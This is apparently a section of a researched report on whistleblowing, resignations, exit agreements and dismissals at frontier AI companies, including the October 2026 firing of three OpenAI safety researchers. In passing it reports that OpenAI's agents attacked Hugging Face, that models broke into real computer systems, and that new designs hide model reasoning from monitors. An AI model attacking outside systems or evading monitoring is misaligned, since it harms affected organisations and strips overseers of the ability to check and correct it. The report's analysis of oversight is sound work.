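| Meta | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| xAI | Unpublished | Unpublished; says it allows anonymous reports | Unpublished; says it protects only reports to regulators | Unpublished; says it protects only reports to regulators |

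The questionnaire answers deserve less weight than a policy that staff can quote to their employer. In 2025 OpenAI chose the answer that it "broadly protected" disclosure to outside parties, which the question said included accredited journalists, but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. The 2026 policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct and discusses protection for going public only in the appendix on the European Union.

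### Whether staff trust the channels

Outsiders can check such details only when a company publishes its policy. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for companies to do so, and more than 35 people and organisations signed up. AIWI (2025) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral as companies that had not published their policies. Once companies publish, AIWI also wants them to release evidence of how well their systems work, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the rate of retaliation. Anthropic published its partial policy five months after the campaign began. Another company, not publicly named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

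A whistleblowing policy helps little if staff have never read it or don't believe it. AIWI, which campaigns for change, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but no representative survey yet shows how common the problem is. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate what they report. Respondents stay anonymous and may skip any question, including the name of their employer. To exclude outsiders, AIWI recruits through selected contacts and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It has promised a report, but the people who respond may be unusually worried or unusually trusting of AIWI, so the results may not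 represent staff as a whole.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. The figure may not describe frontier developers, since many people who work with AI have jobs elsewhere. But it suggests a problem that an anonymous hotline cannot solve, because OpenAI wants most safety concerns to come up in meetings, where everyone can see who is objecting.

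AIWI also warns that internal reporting can be dangerous, citing figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported internally. The same was true in 95% of documented retaliation cases. Since most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, most victims of retaliation would have done so even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The gap between the percentages suggests some extra risk, but we can't tell how much because the percentages describe different groups of people. One plausible reason for a gap is that companies can't punish people for confidential reports to a regulator if they never learn about those reports.

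Many objections bypass formal channels. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI, and a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that "it's what we've all been saying". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some AI workers then directly urged top executives to pause development. That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Staff may have influenced both men, but so may the publicity, and both had already written about the dangers of AI.

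### Boards and outside evaluators

Employees can also approach a board member. In the summer of 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was worried about new model designs that would write out less of the reasoning that researchers read to see what a model is doing. He and others proposed that companies agree not to build designs that hide this reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He was one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired. Its research leaders have still said they agree that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

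Outside evaluators can't overrule management as a board can, but they may be able to warn the public, while board members are not usually free to publish what they learn. Evaluators who work inside a company can also hear concerns from its staff. In 2026, OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Anthropic goes further in its agreement with METR by asking staff to share information.

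Confidentiality terms limit what staff can tell an evaluator. Under Anthropic's exception for model architectures, one of its engineers could not explain Balesni's worry to METR in any technical detail, because the worry is about architecture. The company has good reason to keep its designs from competitors, but the exception covers one of the main things a safety researcher might need to report.

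Other terms limit what the evaluator can publish. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Readers cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment. Anthropic's scaling policy partly addresses this in its rules for outside reviews of Risk Reports. Reviewers see an almost complete report and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any matter to a disagreement with the company, so readers can learn if something important is missing. Reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review.

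Anthropic must arrange such a review only if it heavily redacts a report on a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. These rules make the reviewers more independent, but they do not guarantee an investigation or a reply to an employee who brings the reviewers a concern.

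Staff also need to know when they may talk to an evaluator. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to remove company secrets from his proposal and discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Investigators later named Greenblatt as a suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's messages to him. Greenblatt denies the allegation. Tomek Korbak, another of the fired researchers, says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors.

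## Refusing work and resigning as individuals

A researcher who has lost the argument inside her company can still decide what to do with her labour. The mildest course is to ask for a different assignment. Joan, whose job is to make the new model cheaper to run, could ask to join another team without explaining why. Her old team would lose her knowledge of the task, but the company would keep her skills and could probably fill the gap internally within days.

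If Joan openly refuses the task, her manager has to answer her reasons or decide whether to punish her, and her colleagues may wonder whether they should refuse too. But he can replace her with someone from less urgent work, so the release may hardly slow down.

If Joan resigns quietly, the company loses all the work she would have done. Hiring someone with scarce skills can take months, and the recruit then has to learn how the company's systems work. If she publishes her reasons, the company also suffers a loss that it cannot repair by replacing her.

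Researchers also improvise ways to refuse work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, calls this a "personal sick-out". It spared her a confrontation but let Google treat her protest as an ordinary absence. She resigned six months later.

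### The counterfactual test

To judge what a resignation achieves, we have to compare it with what would have happened if the person had stayed. For someone leaving a project she thinks harmful, the comparison has three parts:

effect of leaving = (leaver's work − replacement's work) + what the departure reveals − influence given up inside.

Suppose Joan resigns, her company takes three months to replace her, and her replacement works at 90% of her speed. Over the first year, the company loses three months of her work plus a tenth of the remaining nine months, or 3.9 months in all. That is much less than the year of work Joan has withdrawn. If a colleague can take over the next day at full speed, the company loses almost nothing on her project.

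The calculation changes when the person leaving does work that protects people. If Joan's job were to test safeguards, those 3.9 months would count against leaving, and so would any chance that her replacement cared less about the results.

The effect of a resignation also depends on where the replacement comes from and where the leaver goes. A company that hires the replacement from a rival leaves that rival with a vacancy. If Joan leaves the industry, the frontier developers together have one fewer experienced researcher until somebody trains another, but if she joins a competitor, her work continues there.

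The other two parts are harder to estimate. A departure can reveal a fact, or simply show that a well-informed person was worried enough to give up her pay. The influence she gives up depends on which decisions she could have changed, and people who like their jobs may overestimate this. None of these quantities can be measured in months of engineering, so the test can help organise a decision but can't calculate the answer.

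### Wiener, Rotblat and Parnas

After the Second World War, a researcher developing guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a wartime paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He acknowledged that scholars customarily shared information with anyone who seriously wanted it, but he had learned from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that doing so could have grave consequences. He thought guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He also said he would not publish future work that could do damage in the hands of militarists.

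Wiener withheld very little, since the paper belonged to the government and he told the researcher to ask for it there. Missile development went ahead. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so he risked less than an employee of the company would have. His refusal mainly changed his own later work, but it also gave other scientists a public argument that they could be responsible for how others used their results.

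The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project after learning, late in 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explained that he had worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In March 1944, at Los Alamos, he had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

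Security officers had compiled a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He rebutted it, but had to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons involving his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve. The Manhattan Project tested its bomb the following July, and nothing suggests that his absence delayed it. Because he hid his motive, his departure could not prompt anyone else to reconsider.

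Rotblat also described why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and planned to argue about its use afterwards, and others feared for their careers. He later moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His later work did far more about nuclear weapons than his departure did, so a fuller version of the test would include what people do after they leave.

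David Parnas, a computer scientist, joined a panel in 1985 that advised on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned within weeks because he believed nobody could ever justifiably trust the software, and he published his reasons as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had done military work for years and did not object to it in general.

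Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer that it will hold under the loads in between, because a slightly heavier lorry has a slightly larger effect. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and one wrong symbol can cause a complete failure, so a program that passes many tests may still fail the next one. In ordinary software, users find the remaining errors and programmers correct them, but this would not work for a missile shield. Its designers could not know in advance how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, could not test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war, and would have no time to repair it during an attack lasting an hour or so. Parnas also examined the proposed remedies, including artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs that programs are correct, and concluded that none would solve these problems.

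The panel continued without him. It reported that the software was feasible if the designers chose a more decentralised system, and the government kept funding the programme. But Parnas started a serious public debate among computer scientists. He had relied on arguments that other experts could check without seeing classified information, and some rejected them. By resigning, he also gave up whatever influence he might have had over the panel's report.

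### Resignations over losing control of AI

Most of the best-known resignations from AI companies concern systems that do not exist yet. Jan Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI, working to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also led its "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to later press accounts, the team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it.

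Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* quotes Leike calling the decision to leave "one of the hardest things I have ever done", because the problem he was leaving was urgent. His work was protective, so by the counterfactual test OpenAI's difficulty in replacing him harmed the public. The company dissolved the team and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment research. By August Schulman had also left, along with seven other researchers named by Fortune (2024). But Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued his research there, so a rival gained some of what OpenAI lost, and he kept a senior post in the field.

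On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on the social network X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, so his own work had contributed directly to what he feared. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left the industry altogether. He thought that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not claim it was fake, and that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

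Coxon had first taken his concerns to his managers and considered a safety job at Anthropic. He decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. He therefore resigned to protest the company's course and had no hidden wrongdoing to disclose.

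He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, and told an audience at Stanford University in November that they were "blood money" but that he liked money. After people ridiculed this online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

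Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Sanders already wanted stricter rules, so Coxon may have given him an opportunity to act more than a reason to. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. On 5 October Coxon testified to New York City Council, which was considering its own AI laws. He said that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that the most advanced development had to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher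 Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

Coxon's resignation seems to have had less effect on investors. Ten weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That week, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters and said that only political action would slow the companies down.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, left the company in October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he criticised a culture of "unimpeded optimism" in which the company expected to fix problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

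OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, monitoring models more closely during training, and holding models back when necessary. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI went further and called the core of Robinson's criticism correct. Companies can act on a complaint like this more easily than on a forecast of catastrophe, because they can hire an aviation safety engineer right away.

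### Resignations over present uses

Other researchers resigned over what their companies were already doing. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from signing its deal with the Pentagon. He wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and ways to monitor how the military used the technology. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), he says he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied, and Google signed a few weeks later.

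Turner resigned in June. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that he had no other job lined up and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Google kept the deal, though Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that the company said it had been receptive to his ideas.

In October Andreas Kirsch resigned over the same military work, arguing that current models were not robust enough for it. Liguori resigned on 20 October. She also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI tools to Israel. She spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract and said that the company's growing military role made her ashamed to work there. Google responded that it reviews public contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns, according to Financial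 Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

Liguori resigned because she could no longer tell people that DeepMind built AI for humanity's benefit while, in her view, it helped armies to kill. She had spent three years using AI to route electricity more efficiently, so her resignation took almost no labour away from military projects and may have slowed work that she considered useful. A strict counterfactual test would make her decision look pointless, but she did not justify it mainly by its effect on the Pentagon. Davis's complicity theory only partly captures her reason, because Liguori's own work contributed so little to the military contracts. Her presence had also lent the company some of its good reputation, which she withdrew by leaving.

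She also disagreed with the researchers who feared a loss of control. HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, reports her view that attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for choices they are making now. A six-week pause in training might partly satisfy Coxon but would address none of Liguori's objections, and a company that gave up all military contracts could still race towards superintelligence.

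In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers, but she feared that the income would eventually tempt it to break such promises, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned the same month. He warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say specifically why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so neither Anthropic nor legislators could tell what he wanted them to change.

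### Whether critics should stay

Researchers who stay argue that somebody will do their job anyway, so it should be someone who worries about the consequences. They also see problems before outsiders do and can sometimes correct them. For example, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, whose report showed the public how large the attack had been, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. If both men had resigned in the spring, other staff might have done the same work, but the outside investigators would have lost two insiders who wanted them to succeed.

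The same case shows that a critic who stays to keep her influence may lose it anyway. OpenAI's reasons for firing the three researchers are disputed, but either way the researchers did not choose when or how to leave.

The case for leaving is that a critic who stays still contributes her labour, and her employer can point to her as proof that it takes the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He stayed because he believed the company was trying its best. The public may have learned more from his candour than it would have from his resignation, because he was responsible for the work he was describing. But a newly hired engineer with milder doubts may conclude that if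 even he can stay, she can too.

The belief that a less careful competitor would take over also has a weakness when many people hold it, because the counterfactual test considers each person's departure separately and leaves out what they could do together. If each of 100 researchers correctly thinks the company could replace her, each will conclude that leaving would achieve little. All 100 will then stay, although the company could not replace them all at once.

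Turner's experience is the clearest test of whether staying can change a particular decision. He had a detailed alternative, access to the chief executive and the sympathy of many colleagues, and about 600 employees signed a petition against classified work. He also persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Google still made its own deal with the Pentagon. Turner believes Dean could have stopped it, because Google would have been very reluctant to lose him, but did not use this power. If Turner is right, influence over the deal depended on being very hard to replace and willing to threaten to leave.

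Resigning has a mixed record too. Leike's warning did not keep his former team together, and the resignations over military work have not ended Google's contracts. Coxon's resignation drew by far the largest public response, although he was fairly junior, revealed no secret and raised a concern that many famous scientists had already voiced. He resigned weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems. That timing probably made people more willing to listen, so another researcher with the same message might not get the same response.

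Even Coxon's effect on the companies is uncertain. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but more than a thousand AI company employees had already asked for a slower pace in July, so the essay may have appeared anyway. The comparison between staying and leaving is also lopsided, because resignations make news while a researcher who talks her manager out of a dangerous experiment usually cannot tell anyone. Companies do not publish how long posts stay empty or how much work slows down after a resignation, so even the simplest part of the counterfactual test lacks data.

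A researcher who stays can at least decide beforehand what would make her leave. Otherwise, like Hirschman's Vietnam-era officials, she may feel more needed the worse the policy gets. Rotblat's condition was clear: he joined to deter a German bomb and left when there would not be one. Setting a condition is harder when a company changes its position in stages. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Turner objected on an internal channel but stayed. When the company signed with the Pentagon 14 months later, he could no longer ask it to keep those pledges.

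## Contracts, shares and dismissal as pressure to stay silent

Researchers who resign over a policy can usually explain why, but until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they did.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits and vested over several years. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Those who signed gave up legal claims against the company, which is common in exit agreements. They also promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested units.

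OpenAI threatened to take away pay that departing employees had already earned if they did not agree to stay silent. In an ordinary severance deal, the employer offers extra money for silence, and an employee who refuses keeps what she already had. Those who signed OpenAI's agreement could not mention it, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because she was content or because she had signed.

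OpenAI could also let a former employee who criticised it keep her units but stop her from selling them. The units did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them mainly at sales that the company organised, and OpenAI's documents let it exclude former employees from those sales.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, which put at risk units worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth by his own estimate. Within two months he was criticising OpenAI publicly. His complaint about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing gained support when two Democrats, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, wrote to Altman that the test had taken place in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, and that Microsoft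 had withdrawn its denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

After Vox published the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that granted similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In August, according to the financial site CapEdge, Altman repeated that OpenAI had removed both kinds of term.

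Whistleblower Network News reported in *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI* that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI, and that five senators asked Altman about employee agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. Another senator wanted records of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

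Altman's point that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units is a weak defence, because a company does not need to carry out a threat when almost everyone complies.

### Pressures that remain

Staff can still lose shares that have not vested. Suppose Joan's company gave her $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and she has worked there for one. If the company dismisses her, she loses $3 million. If she thinks criticising a release would raise her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the expected cost of speaking is 5% of $3 million, or $150,000. Companies use vesting mainly to keep staff from leaving, but it also discourages criticism, whether or not they intend it to.

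Vested shares also give people a reason to protect the company's value. In 2025 Todor Markov and 11 other former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov signed even though, as he told Fortune (2025), much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His case shows that people can resist this pressure, but former employees who declined to sign for financial reasons would not appear in the filing.

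A company that controls when staff can sell their shares has further influence over them. That influence weakens when the shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November 2026, because former employees can eventually sell to anyone.

Confidentiality terms give an employer more discretion. A safety researcher can hardly have a useful conversation with an outside expert without coming close to confidential information, and she may not know exactly what she is allowed to say. If a newspaper publishes a secret, the company may investigate everyone who talks to outsiders, including people who had nothing to do with the leak.

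Researchers also have to think about their next job, because only a few companies train the largest models. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly criticised the company's treatment of a small nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law. He wrote that he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). A year later he still worked there. Rivals sometimes hire critics, as Anthropic hired Leike, so public disagreement alone may not ruin a career. An accusation of leaking is more dangerous, because every other laboratory also has secrets to protect.

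### The pretext problem

Outsiders have particular trouble telling when an AI company's stated reason for dismissing someone is a pretext that hides the real one. Staff who worry about safety talk to outside experts more than their colleagues do, so they are more likely to break a confidentiality rule, and an honest employer will sometimes dismiss them for it. But if the rules are so broad that most people have broken one, a dishonest employer can pick out a critic, find a violation and make much the same announcement.

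Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 was an early dispute of this kind. Google told Gebru, who co-led a team studying the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them, they could agree a date for her to leave. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. Google said it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect because parts of that email fell short of what it expected from a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted too late for a proper review.

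OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from its superalignment team in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had earlier warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he believed this warning was the real reason he was fired. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

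In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's protections against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns for such laws. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

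Outsiders can judge some of these cases better than others. Gebru and Google both argued their positions in detail, and mostly disagreed about whether her email was a resignation and whether the review of her paper was fair. Aschenbrenner's dispute depends on a document that few people have seen. The executive's alleged misconduct is unrelated to her warning about the adult mode, so knowing more about the mode would not help anyone decide whether the accusation was true.

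The best evidence that the stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext would be that colleagues who broke the same rule but had not criticised the company kept their jobs. It would also help to know whether the rule was already in writing and whether the employer later changed its explanation. Timing alone is weaker evidence, because people who often raise concerns will usually have raised one shortly before any dismissal.

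Some of this evidence can emerge in court, because a lawsuit can force an employer to produce internal messages that it would not publish voluntarily. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California. His claim, which is still unproven, is that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to the leadership.

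### The dismissals of October 2026

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October 2026 had worked on some of its most sensitive safety problems. They describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. Tomek Korbak helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why its newest models, the Astra generation, had become harder to monitor. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined "pacing", the term for slowing development that the July petition made popular. Mikita Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended and had helped found Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies misaligned AI.

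All three had publicly expressed alarm. According to thezvi, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the report's source. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Wang, Balesni and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones.

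Security officers found that some of the phones had Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher they suspected of leaking. The researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. Korbak had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt, because METR had hired him to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack. They had also used OpenAI's internal Slack messaging service. A week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the researchers to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

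Each researcher reported a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

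OpenAI gave few details in public. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

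In the letter they published on 8 October, the researchers denied being the source for The Information. They said the article had damaged their effort to persuade companies not to build models that nobody could monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. According to the letter, Wang had once needed access to the executive's email for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not done so. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

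They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for how staff could work with safety groups. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. But the company defended the firings, saying on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", CBS News reported. It added that it tolerated good-faith mistakes and did not fire people for raising concerns.

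| Issue | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal chats | Some of the researchers used disappearing messages with Greenblatt | Whether this was misconduct or ordinary security practice | What it believes the messages contained |
| Work with outside groups | Korbak was the technical contact for METR; Balesni worked on a proposal for the whole industry | Whether they went beyond what their jobs allowed | Which conversations broke which rules |
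| Confidential information | OpenAI was investigating a leak | Whether any of the three mishandled information; they deny sharing secrets outside the company | What information it means, and whether it has found the leaker |
| The executive's email | Wang still had access to it | Whether she opened one message by accident or repeatedly misused the access | What she did that broke a rule |
| Motive | All three had raised safety concerns | Whether those concerns influenced the decision | How it treated the other people it questioned |

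Some of OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. A spokeswoman later said that using Signal was not the only reason for the firings, which implies that it was one of them. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email, so Wang's alleged violation must have been something she did with it. If the firings had nothing to do with METR, it is odd that Korbak heard no other reason. He may have misunderstood, or the manager who dismissed him may have explained it badly. OpenAI could settle this by giving him its reasons in writing.

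How OpenAI treated other staff matters most in judging whether its stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext. The researchers' account would be much more likely if colleagues who had similar Signal chats but had not criticised OpenAI kept their jobs. If the company fired everyone it found using disappearing messages with a suspected leaker, its own account would be more plausible.

Even Balesni has become less definite. He called the firings "pretextual" in October, but after the Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events, he wrote that part of him hoped they resulted from a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case, the dismissals would be unfair but not a deliberate punishment for dissent.

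On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They wanted him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The legislators also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

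### The case for guarding model designs

OpenAI has good reasons to keep its model designs secret. Someone can explain the idea behind a new design in a short conversation, whereas a trained model is an enormous file that needs powerful computers to run. A rival with enough chips can then use the design, and OpenAI cannot make it secret again.

A company that loses trade secrets to a rival may not be able to recover its losses by suing that rival. xAI accused OpenAI of violating trade secrets law after eight xAI employees moved there. Law360's *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI's claims concerned the conduct of the former employees and not misconduct by OpenAI. If a company cannot recover its losses from the competitor that benefits, it has more reason to stop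 secrets from leaving. OpenAI also had recent reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal reports that shortly before news of the Signal chats, authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

Companies can have safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. If a design makes a model more capable but harder to monitor, publishing it encourages competitors to copy it. Pachocki feared that the September report would start a race to build such models. Even Anthropic's agreement with METR leaves out model architectures.

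Disappearing messages make a leak investigation harder to resolve fairly. If an employee has talked to a suspected leaker and the messages no longer exist, the company can neither prove that he revealed anything nor clear him. It might reasonably decide not to trust him with its most valuable secrets. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, and they do leave less for a hacker to steal. A company that wants its staff to stop using them should say so before it finds such chats on their phones.

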